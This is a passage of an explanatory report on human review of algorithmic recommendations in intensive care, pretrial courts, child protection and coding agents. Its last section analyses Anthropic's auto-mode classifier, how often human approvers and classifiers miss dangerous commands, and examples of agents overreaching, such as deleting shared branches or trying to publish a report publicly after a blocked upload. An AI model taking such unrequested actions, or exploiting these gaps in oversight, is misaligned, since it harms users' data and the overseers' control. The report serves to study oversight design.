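The simulation probably overstates how many unsafe doses doctors would stop in practice. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme overdoses or underdoses, which they acknowledge could inflate the result. The doctors were under no time pressure and saw only six recommendations, too few for habituation to set in. They also knew that nobody had tested the AI on real patients, which gave them good reason to be suspicious of it.

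One recommendation in three was unsafe, and a doctor who has just seen a dangerous recommendation is likely to check the next one carefully. Suppose only 2% were unsafe and the doctors' rejection rates stayed the same. In every 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so about 94% of the treatments they stopped would be safe. In the invented case used earlier, a bad action does 100 units of harm and a wrong rejection loses 5. With those values, the approval step would gain only 0.04 units per decision over direct control, and it would do worse than direct control if the catch rate fell by more than about two percentage points.

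In intensive care, a wrong rejection may do less harm than that, because the doctor falls back on their own prescription, which is often just as good. "Safe" in this study meant only that the dose was reasonable, so a doctor who replaced it with another reasonable dose did no harm.

The 83% partly measures how well doctors agree with each other, because an unsafe dose was by design one that most doctors would think inappropriate. Specialists agreed on which doses were unsafe before the study began. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports that doctors in the pilot agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings.

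### When the wrong advice is plausible

Wrong advice is harder to reject when a competent colleague might have given it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) included plausible but wrong suggestions in an experiment on reading mammograms. Radiologists at every level of experience showed automation bias and were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced were affected least.

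Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Sivaraman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that experienced clinicians often dismiss advice regardless of its quality, while novices rely too much on wrong advice. Such experienced clinicians would have high catch and false rejection rates, and such novices would have low rates of both, so neither group would be good at telling good advice from bad.

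Bias can be hard to notice for the same reason. In *Just Following AI Orders*, participants decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial bias. When a biased algorithm told them what to do, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often in emergencies involving African Americans. Each recommendation might look reasonable by itself because the police are sometimes the right choice. The bias appears only across many cases.

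In 2025, Dane Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University published a larger study of wrong advice, which tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten past patient cases. Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025) reports the main finding, that participants did much worse when the AI was wrong. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey argues that a system is ready for safety-critical settings only if people and the AI together can cope when the algorithm performs badly. Nearly all the participants were students, so the effect may differ in size for intensive care doctors.

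### Doctors who improved on poor advice

In the most relevant recent experiment, doctors handled imperfect sepsis advice fairly well. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used real recommendations instead of invented ones. The study's program finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

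They first evaluated the program on the records of 6,928 patients, again with weighted importance sampling. Overall, its estimated value was higher than the doctors'. But for patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems, its advantage was significantly smaller, and the doctors' estimated value was slightly higher. In an earlier study by the same group, clinicians said they most wanted help with complicated cases.

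The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six complicated cases each. Five experienced specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand without seeing the AI's advice, and a physician's choice counted as optimal if the specialists had given it the top rating for that patient. Each physician saw advice in one of three formats and treated one case without advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if always followed |
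|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than the program would have done by itself, so in these cases it was clearly better to have a human make the decision. They also did better than physicians without advice (56.3% against 47.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped.

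Physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions when they had seen the recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, which looks like automation bias. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different level of vasopressor. These adjusted plans were optimal much more often than plans further from the recommendation.

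Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. One participant reported spending more time on the case because it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. This explanation is tentative because only seven participants described thinking harder.

The less direct formats did no better than no advice, although the researchers had expected them to protect physicians from bad advice. Several participants found conflicting options confusing, and 23 of those who were told what to avoid said they would rather know what to do. This result contrasts with *Just Following AI Orders*, where direct instructions spread the algorithm's bias. The results may differ because intensive care doctors already had their own plan to compare with the recommendation.

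The experiment used written cases, and most participants worked in academic hospitals. It also left out routine cases, where the program had looked better than the doctors and where a reviewer might pay less attention.

### When the policy should disagree

A policy can improve treatment only in cases where it disagrees with the doctor. Festor and colleagues call the resulting problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma." The AI's unusual recommendations lead to better results on average but are sometimes wrong, and the doctor has no explanation that would show which ones are wrong.

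An invented example shows why the catch rate alone is misleading here. Suppose 70 of 100 recommendations match the doctor's plan. Among the 30 that differ, 20 are better than the doctor's plan by 1 unit each, and 10 are worse by 3 units each.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Gain over the doctor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every disagreement | 100% | 22% | 0 |
| Accepts 60% of the better ones and 20% of the worse ones | 80% | 9% | +6 |
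| Accepts 60% of both | 40% | 9% | −6 |
| Accepts everything (direct control) | 0% | 0% | −10 |

The reviewer who rejects every disagreement has a perfect catch rate, but patients get the same treatment they would have had without the policy, so the hospital gains nothing from paying for the system and the review. Rates of 100% and 22% are not far from the 83% and 29% on the simulated ward, so a doctor who merely rejected unfamiliar doses could have produced a similar result.

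In general, let d be the share of recommendations that differ from the doctor's plan, and q the share of those that are better. If accepting a better one gains g and accepting a worse one loses m, and the reviewer accepts them at rates u and v, the average gain is

d · [ q·u·g − (1 − q)·v·m ]

A reviewer who can't tell improvements from errors accepts both at the same rate (u = v), which scales the result of direct control. Such a reviewer can never do better than both letting the policy act and ignoring it. Approval is useful only if the reviewer accepts improvements at a higher rate than errors, and how much higher depends on the size of the losses. If a worse recommendation caused a loss of 1 unit in the example instead of 3, direct control would gain 10, the same as the most discerning reviewer in the table.

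Conversely, if q is low because the policy learned from noise in the records, a doctor is right to reject every unusual recommendation. The dispute over the AI Clinician's value is largely about q, and a doctor at the bedside cannot resolve it.

### Twenty-four clinicians and the AI Clinician

The earlier study by Sivaraman and colleagues shows what clinicians do with such disagreements. They built an interface for the rebuilt AI Clinician and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four patients from the records. They chose moments when the policy's recommendation differed substantially from what most doctors had done. Each clinician decided on the first patient's treatment without the policy's advice and on the other three with it.

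With the advice, clinicians made the same choice as the AI in about 42% of decisions, compared with 33% when they couldn't see it. Explanations made them rate the AI as more useful and more reassuring, but had no clear effect on how often they followed it. The researchers found four patterns of behaviour:

- Seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision.
- Twelve *negotiated*: they accepted part of a recommendation, such as the fluid but not the vasopressor, or postponed part of it.
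- Three either accepted a recommendation completely or rejected it, depending mostly on how sure they were themselves.
- Two accepted at least some of the advice every time.

When doctors negotiate over a recommendation and follow only part of it, the policy becomes harder to evaluate as well as to approve. The estimated value of the AI Clinician assumes that patients receive the combination of drugs it recommends, at the recommended time. Nobody has estimated, even from past records, the value of giving the recommended fluid dose, leaving out the vasopressor and checking again in two hours. Patients could do better or worse than they would if either the policy or the doctor decided alone.

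Clinicians often rejected advice because it departed from the guidelines, which generally recommend fluids first and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. One said, "we never jump straight to vasopressors". Yet some evidence suggests that giving vasopressors early may help, and the AI Clinician's overall strategy was to use more vasopressor and less fluid. If that strategy is better, these clinicians rejected the part of the policy that would have helped their patients.

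Other objections were about the policy's dose levels and timing rather than about being conservative. The dose levels came from dividing past doses into equal-sized groups, and one level was 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. The policy also fixed treatment for four hours at a time, while clinicians preferred to give some fluid and reassess within an hour or two.

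Eleven clinicians wanted information that the AI didn't have. One said that if the AI disagreed, they would raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, perhaps do an ultrasound scan, and then decide how much fluid to give. Doing such tests is probably the most useful way for a human reviewer to respond to an unusual recommendation, because they provide evidence about whether it is right. But they take several minutes, and the doctors on the simulated ward didn't look again at the patient or the chart any more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one.

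### What a bedside trial would have to detect

As of October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues consider it unclear whether sepsis treatment systems would improve decisions in practice. They observe that earlier evaluations studied either the AI's output alone or how often clinicians accepted its advice, good or bad.

A randomised trial at the bedside could measure survival without anyone having to judge individual doses, but requiring doctors' approval could make a benefit harder to detect. Suppose following the policy completely would reduce deaths from 22.5% to 20.5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 6,600 patients in each group. If doctors rejected half the recommendations that differed from their own plans, regardless of quality, the difference would shrink to one percentage point and the trial would need about 27,000 patients in each group. If they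 rejected nearly all of them, patients in the two groups would receive almost the same treatment, and the trial would find no benefit however good the policy was.

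## Courts and child protection: are human overrides better than the score?

In many US courts, a judge deciding whether to jail someone before trial sees a risk score, and often a recommendation based on it, but can ignore both. Courts record the recommendation, the decision and any later arrest, so researchers can study thousands of real overrides instead of a few hundred simulated ones.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that most tools in use are conventional statistical scoring rules. The scores predict what a defendant will do if released. They don't come from reinforcement learning, and people choose the score at which a tool recommends detention. The predictions are only moderately good. Pretrial tools give a randomly chosen defendant who later misbehaved a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't about 64–73%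 of the time.

### From score to recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of *misconduct*, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The city's tool works in three steps:

1. It adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges. One total, from 0 to 73, is for missing court, and another, from 0 to 30, is for a new arrest.
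2. It converts each total to a score from 1 to 6.
3. If the score for a new arrest is 6, it recommends detention. Otherwise it recommends release, in most cases with regular check-ins.

The judge receives a report with both scores and the recommendation. The report also contains facts that the tool doesn't use, such as a description of the alleged crime and whether the defendant is homeless. Judges generally decide based on this report before the hearing, which usually takes less than five minutes.

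Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of them, and the judges released 54% of those defendants. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, counting anyone who couldn't pay bail as detained. Overall, they overrode about 18% of the recommendations, or roughly 6,800. They still paid some attention to the tool, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

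### Why overrides are hard to judge

A court finds out whether a defendant would turn up to court and stay out of trouble only if the judge releases that person. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Because of it, court records can show what happened after a judge released someone against the tool's advice, but not what would have happened if she had released someone she detained against its advice.

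Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants who have the same score, and 12 of the 80, or 15%, misbehave. The 20 she detained could have had a much higher rate, since she may have detained them because the report described threats to a witness. The records show only that between 12 and 32 of the 100 would have misbehaved if all had been released. When Angelova and colleagues tried bounds of this kind on their own data, the results were compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

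They got round the problem by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases more or less at random within a shift. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, and differences between judges can fill in some of the missing outcomes. The method goes as follows:

1. Choose a cutoff and take every defendant whose score is at or below it. These are the people the algorithm would release if it used that cutoff.
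2. For each judge, find the share of this group that she released, and the share of those released who misbehaved.
3. Plot the judges on a graph, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The misconduct rate at that end of the line is an estimate for the whole group, including the people whom some judges detained.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.
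5. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

If judge j releases a share R of defendants and a share M of those released misbehave, her result is

Δ = M − M_alg(R)

where M_alg(R) is the misconduct rate if the algorithm released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive Δ means that the judge did worse.

Comparing the judge and the score at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A strict judge may override the tool often because she wants fewer people released, but her Δ is zero unless she releases some defendants with higher scores than others she detains.

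### Most judges did worse than the score

On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. After correcting for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They report the same split in the version of the study for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

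They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Overall, 15.9% of the defendants the judges released misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. Per 1,000 cases, the judges released about 830 people, of whom 132 misbehaved. Releasing everyone would have led to about 147 cases of misconduct, so detaining 170 people prevented about 15. Detaining 170 people at random would have prevented about 25.

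The estimates depend on extending the lines correctly. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst outcomes among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Other goals don't seem to explain the judges' results. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests for violent crimes, which judges might care more about preventing than missed court dates, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

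A harder problem is that arrests measure crime imperfectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on police resources. A score fitted to arrest records looks more accurate for predicting where the police make arrests, and a judge who tries to allow for differences in policing would look less accurate. The results were similar for missed court dates alone, which don't have this problem.

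### What set the better judges apart

Judges who did well overrode the tool about as often as the others. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and legal training didn't predict a judge's performance. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The two groups of judges also used the tool's own inputs in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model for each group to predict its release decisions from those inputs alone. The better judges outperformed their model, while the other judges did worse than theirs. Both groups had access to the same kind of extra information, so the difference came from how they used it, which improved the better judges' decisions and added noise to the others'.

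The reports give some idea of what the weaker judges got wrong. These judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither predicts misconduct well. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people accused of violence against an adult, an accusation that does predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

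After weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate dropped by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the case revealed next to nothing about the next defendants. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones put more weight on race, and the better ones on mental health, drug use and money.

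These comparisons are only suggestive. The researchers counted a judge as "high-skill" if there was less than a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, so that group may include some judges who did worse. The division does seem to reflect lasting differences between judges, because a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted her results in the second half fairly well.

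The researchers say that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well an individual judge performs, even with several hundred cases per judge on average. It would therefore be hard to let only the best judges override the tool and require everyone else to follow it. A hospital or company with fewer recorded overrides would find it even harder to tell which of its reviewers to trust.

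Other work also suggests that inconsistency is much of the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained to imitate judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. The model had learned the judges' general habits without the variation from case to case. Rambachan, who analysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges want, estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's was clearly better where judges made such mistakes, but replacing all their decisions was better only under some views of how to balance crime against detention.

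### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Angelova and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges who had the tool, so their study doesn't show whether the tool improved the judges' decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested whether a tool did so in Dane County, Wisconsin. That tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on nine factors, including age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either *cash bail*, where the defendant must deposit money to be released, or a *signature bond*, where no deposit is needed.

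The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. In a randomly chosen half, the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. In the rest, only the researchers saw the recommendation, so they could measure how often the judge agreed with it without seeing it.

| PSA recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
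| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |

Seeing the recommendation raised overall agreement from about 70% to 75.5%, so most of that agreement would have occurred without any advice. This is another reason not to read a high approval rate as a sign of deference. The override rates in the last column are close to the 54% and 12% in the city Angelova studied, though the tool and the decision were different.

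The selective labels problem arises here too, because nobody knows how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around this because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, even though nobody knows that share. If the judge gives signature bonds to 55 such people per 100 cases without the PSA and to 57 with it, then 2 fewer of them per 100 cases must have received unnecessary cash bail with the PSA, whether their total number is 60 or 90.

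The recommendations changed some of the judge's decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share that were wrong. The shares of unnecessary cash bail and of signature bonds followed by misconduct were also about the same with and without the recommendations. These results held for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and across sexes and racial groups.

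The judge made every decision in the trial, but the researchers could still set limits on the difference between the PSA's error rate and the judge's. Where the two agreed, they made the same errors, so those cases cancel out. Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the records show how the defendant behaved. The only uncertainty comes from cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail. The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher when the outcome was new violent crime. The large language model Llama 3 had the same tendency when the researchers gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to decide.

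Whether the data clearly favoured the judge over the PSA depended on how bad each error was considered to be. For missed court dates, they did so only if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the results were ambiguous, and no ratio between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the PSA.

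The researchers present these results as an illustration of their method, because they had data from only about 40% of the cases in the trial. The final version, which Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025, uses the same interim data and reaches the same conclusions.

### How both studies can be right

In one study the algorithm did better than most judges, and in the other, from Wisconsin, it did worse than the judge. The studies covered different places and tools, and the Wisconsin court may have had better judges. The decisions were different too, since some people given cash bail pay it and go home. But the results could have differed even with the same judges and tool, because the studies made different comparisons.

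In an invented group of 100 defendants, 15 would misbehave if released. The judge detains 20, while the algorithm, which has a strict cutoff, recommends detaining 36.

| Who decides | Detained | Detained unnecessarily | Released and misbehaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Algorithm at its own cutoff | 36 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 20 | 13 | 8 | 21 |

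Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the first two rows, where the judge makes fewer errors. Angelova and colleagues compare the first and last rows, where the algorithm makes fewer. The score ranks people better than the judge does, but the cutoff was too strict for someone who regards both errors as equally bad. For someone who thinks a release followed by misconduct is more than 2.2 times as bad as an unnecessary detention, even the strict cutoff is better than the judge.

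In the Wisconsin trial, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25% without seeing the recommendation. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If that is the only outcome counted, nearly all cash bail is an error, and the judge is bound to look better for imposing it less often. The trial is good evidence against following the PSA's recommendations automatically, but weaker evidence against using its scores with a different cutoff.

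Changing the cutoff wouldn't necessarily make the tool more useful as advice. If judges add noise when they override a score, as most did in the city Angelova studied, their overrides could keep much of the benefit of a better ranking from reaching defendants.

### When a recommendation shares the blame

A recommendation can influence a judge even if it contains no new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a policy change in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether a defendant was classed as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began to recommend that judges not set money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. High-risk defendants got no such recommendation, so they could serve as a comparison group.

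Decisions without money bail rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to the high-risk group. Part of this rise may have occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To estimate the size of this effect, Albright compared decisions on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, before and after the policy. The risk level changes at that boundary, but the recommendation doesn't. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases before the policy.

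After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among marginal defendants, those just below the high-risk cutoff. Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could have learned almost nothing new from these defendants' risk levels, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

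If judges used recommendations only as information about risk, a recommendation based on a prediction they already had should not have changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If the state recommended releasing someone who then commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation instead of all of it falling on the judge.

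A judge who follows a recommendation to avoid blame isn't necessarily showing automation bias, because the judge may have checked it and still have doubts. Training people to check more carefully wouldn't solve that problem. An approval gate may therefore catch few errors because approvers get in more trouble for rejecting a recommendation that turns out to be right than for approving one that turns out to be wrong.

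The evidence that fear of blame influenced judges is indirect, since Albright measured their decisions rather than their fears. Judges could also have read the recommendation as an instruction, or as a sign of what their colleagues would consider normal. And fear of blame doesn't always determine what judges do. Judges in Angelova's city released defendants in more than half of the cases where the recommendation was to detain, although a judge who does this is especially exposed if things go wrong.

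Overall, research on courts shows little sign that judges defer heavily to risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no evidence that judges rely on them too much. They cite Stevenson and Doleac, who found that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time. If judges had got used to approving whatever the tool recommended, its influence should have grown.

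### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In the court studies, nobody can say for certain which individual recommendations were wrong. In child protection, a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to identify wrong recommendations, much as planted errors did in the simulated intensive care unit. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect in the county, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. A statistical tool gives the screener a risk score for the report, from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family.

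*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the live system miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both versions. Screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow it when the score on the screen was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where a decision not to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

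The screeners didn't know about the fault and couldn't see the correct score. But they had the caller's account of what had happened to the child, which the tool didn't use, and could look up the family's records themselves. That gave them a way to notice when a score didn't fit the case. A reviewer who sees only the program's inputs has no such independent check.

In this study, a score is wrong if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct inputs. Even a correctly calculated score could be a poor guide to the danger a particular child is in. The study therefore shows that screeners can partly compensate for faulty data, which is a narrower skill than recognizing when a properly working tool gives a misleading score.

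In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied the tool's ordinary operation in the same county, comparing four years of screeners' decisions with what the tool would have decided alone. The gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20% under the tool, and the screeners reduced it to 9%. The effect on accuracy was less clear, and a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that screeners found more of the children in danger.

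## Software agents: permission prompts and automatic review

A coding agent is a program in which a language model does programming work on its user's computer. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. This cycle sometimes repeats hundreds of times in one session. Commands run with the user's access rights, so a mistake can delete files, damage a shared database or publish private code.

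An approval step is easy to add to a software agent because nothing happens until the software runs the command. Measuring how often the step catches dangerous actions is also easier than in a hospital or a court, because a researcher can replace a harmless request with a dangerous one, record whether the user approves it, and block the command either way.

### Ways to control an agent's commands

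Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. The user sees the command on screen and approves or refuses it. If the user is away, the agent waits, which wastes time but is usually harmless, since a half-finished program rarely gets worse by itself. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) quote a programmer who felt that prompts defeat the point of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

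There are several alternatives to asking about every action.

| Arrangement | What decides whether a command runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | The user, at the time | Frequent interruptions |
| Standing rules | Rules the user wrote earlier: allow, ask or never | A rule may not suit a later case |
| Sandbox | Nobody, but the command can reach only certain files and networks | Blocks legitimate work outside those limits |
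| No prompts | Nobody | No protection |
| Classifier | A second language model | Mistakes in both directions |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. By default, three of them asked before changing files in the user's project and three didn't. Only two ran commands in a sandbox by default, and both offered to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it failed inside.

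### What users do with the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains the change, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

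As in the hospital trials, the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well people check. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, users who caught every one would have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than users who caught none. The contrast with plans suggests that the same users do reject requests when a request needs thought. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how well they check either.

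Many users have also removed the prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without a prompt, and almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. For these users, the classifier replaces little or no human review.

In a survey of programmers by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra access rights.

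*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, so developers who review code carefully don't seem to review commands with the same care. A command can have effects, such as reading a password file, that reviewing the finished code won't reveal.

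Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to make people check. But these are all self-reports, and people may misjudge how carefully they read.

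### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing harmful.

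The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Adding them as a second check would therefore have raised the total caught only to 943, or 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Tiredness can't explain most of the failure, because even the early testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. The capacity model described earlier is therefore far too generous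 here in assuming a fresh reviewer who catches everything.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports a change it was making to the product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no project or data of their own to lose, so they may have checked less carefully than developers whose own files are at risk. But they knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which usually makes people more careful.

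The test covers only dangerous commands, so the false rejection rate has to be estimated from other data. Ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts, so their false rejection rate is about 3% or less. In the earlier invented case, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions and rejects 3% of good ones prevents 0.27 units of harm per decision but loses 0.35 units through rejected good actions and reviewing time. The gate would therefore do slightly worse than direct control, even with a low false rejection rate.

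Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a language model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions and don't show how common such harm is overall.

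### A classifier as the gate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier, a second language model that checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Some actions skip this check, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, where the user can see and reverse the changes. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they could make a bad action sound reasonable.

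The second question is necessary because most of the mistakes Anthropic considered come from an agent that is trying to help. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old copies of the code). The agent prepares to delete copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. The same command would be fine if the user had asked to delete the shared copies.

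The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, then a slower check that uses reasoning to review whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested the checks on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
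| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, that trade is worthwhile unless a missed action does more than about 780 times the harm of a needless block. A needless block usually means one retry, perhaps a few seconds, so a missed action that destroys a day's work could easily exceed that ratio. But the strict version, without the slower check, would be hard to use. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and at a false alarm rate of 8.5% an agent would reach twenty after about 235 harmless actions.

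With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The rate also depends on the kind of action. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company, and 11% of the commands in the later test with paid testers. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Unlike a formally derived shield, the classifier offers no guarantee for any class of action.

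Blocking an action usually disrupts the task little, partly because the agent receives a reason for the refusal and normally finds a safer way to do the task. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. As in the warehouse example, users have a reason to look closely at a request that comes only when something has gone wrong.

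Anthropic advises users to review for themselves any high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers are using. In March it said that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of such changes, and was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action. This advice is consistent with the 13.6% only if people review a few important changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts. That is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate for careful reviewers.

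### When the approvers aren't programmers

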